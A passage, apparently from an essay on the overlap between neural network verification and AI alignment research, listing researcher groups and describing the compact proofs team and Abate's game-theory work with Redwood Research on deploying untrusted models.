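| Wadhwa and colleagues | One verification group | Both, though the safety work is mostly about testing models |
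| Nazeri and colleagues | Formal methods and control researchers | Both, including work by ARC |
| Agarwal | One independent researcher | Both, including *Reluplex* and work on reward hacking |

The compact proofs team came closest to combining verification and alignment researchers. Gross had written a doctoral thesis on proof-based software, and a mentoring programme for alignment students in Cambridge brought some of the others together. But none of the eight members was known for building neural network verifiers. Nazeri's co-author Alessandro Abate had more direct contact with alignment researchers. In 2024 he wrote a paper with Charlie Griffin and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research that uses game theory to study how to deploy an untrusted model.
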